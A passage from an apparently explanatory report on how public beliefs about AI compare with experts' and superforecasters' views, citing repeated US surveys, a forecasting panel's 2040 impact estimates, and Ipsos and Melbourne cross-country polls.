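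Experts can also be badly wrong about the public. Yam told Wiblin that nearly 80% of experts thought people in the United States interact with AI several times a day or more, while only 27% of adults said they did. Part of the gap arises because people do not notice the AI in their maps or video recommendations. But experts who overestimate how often people use AI may wrongly blame stubbornness for opinions that come from having seen little of it.

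### Whether beliefs are catching up

If public beliefs lag because news about AI takes time to spread, repeated surveys should show those beliefs changing. Several pollsters have asked the same or nearly the same question more than once. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) tracks how much Americans feel they know about AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* gives the share of registered voters who were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025 and how that share had changed over two years. Stanford HAI reproduces results from Ipsos, which has surveyed people in about 30 countries every year since 2022. The table shows these results alongside Pew's figures and the forecasting panel's.

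| Measure | Source | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI chatbots | Gottfried and colleagues | 33% (2024) | 49% (2026) |
| Have heard a lot about AI | Stanford HAI | 26% (2022) | 47% (2025) |
| Extremely or very worried | Fox News | 56% (2023) | 63% (2025) |
| Know a great deal or a good amount about AI | Quinnipiac University Poll | 47% (April 2025) | 45% (March 2026) |
| Expect AI to change daily life profoundly within 3–5 years, about 30 countries | Stanford HAI | 60% (2022) | 67% (2025) |
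| Think AI very likely to replace their own job within 5 years, same countries | Stanford HAI | 11% (2024) | 11% (2025) |
| Expected impact by 2040, public (scale of 1 to 10) | Forecasting Research Institute | 7.18 (2025) | 7.25 (2026) |

Use of AI, awareness of it and worry about it have all risen a good deal. People's sense of how much they know about AI and how much it will change things has moved much less. Most of the rise in the share who expect AI to profoundly change daily life came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new. The share rose by only one percentage point over the next two years, although AI progress sped up.

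Self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of actual knowledge, because people who learn more about a fast-moving subject also find out how much they have missed. Pew's comparison of chatbot use is also slightly uneven, because in 2024 it asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots, and asked whether they had "ever used" one.

The last row is the most useful because the panel also asked experts and superforecasters the same question. It uses a scale by the forecaster Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. In the nine months to spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose by only 0.07. The gap between superforecasters and experts shrank by about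 half, and the gap between the public and experts grew from 0.68 levels to 0.81.

These changes are all small compared with how much individual estimates moved. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their estimate by more than a full level and 11% lowered it by more than a full level. Nobody yet knows what AI's impact in 2040 will be, so the experts' new estimates may be more or less accurate than their old ones. But the public hardly reacted to nine months of news that led better-informed people to raise their estimates. If progress is fast and the public's beliefs don't change, the gap will widen.

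Many people believe that very powerful AI will eventually arrive. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for limits on AI, found in October 2025 that a majority of Americans thought someone would develop superhuman AI. Nearly three quarters wanted advanced AI to be developed slowly and under heavy regulation. The group may have chosen questions that favored its cause, but the first result is consistent with a public that expects large changes and places them too far in the future.

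### Outside the United States

Opinions about AI differ so much between countries that American results are a poor guide to the rest of the world. Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. More than 80% of people in China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. Most Americans (67%) and Canadians (68%) expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, while over 60% of people in India, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria and South Korea expected it to create more.

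People in these countries can read about much the same models, so they probably disagree more about how AI will affect them than about what it can do. Their views may also differ because some have more experience with AI. The University of Melbourne surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries and found that over 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of North America and Europe. The survey was online, though, and in Nigeria it mostly reached city dwellers with more education than average.

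A Malaysian who expects profound change may just be more optimistic about technology than an American who does not. Neither Ipsos nor the Melbourne researchers asked for a number that anyone can check later, as the forecasting panel did with time horizons. Adding one such question to the yearly Ipsos survey could show whether people in the more optimistic countries also make better forecasts.
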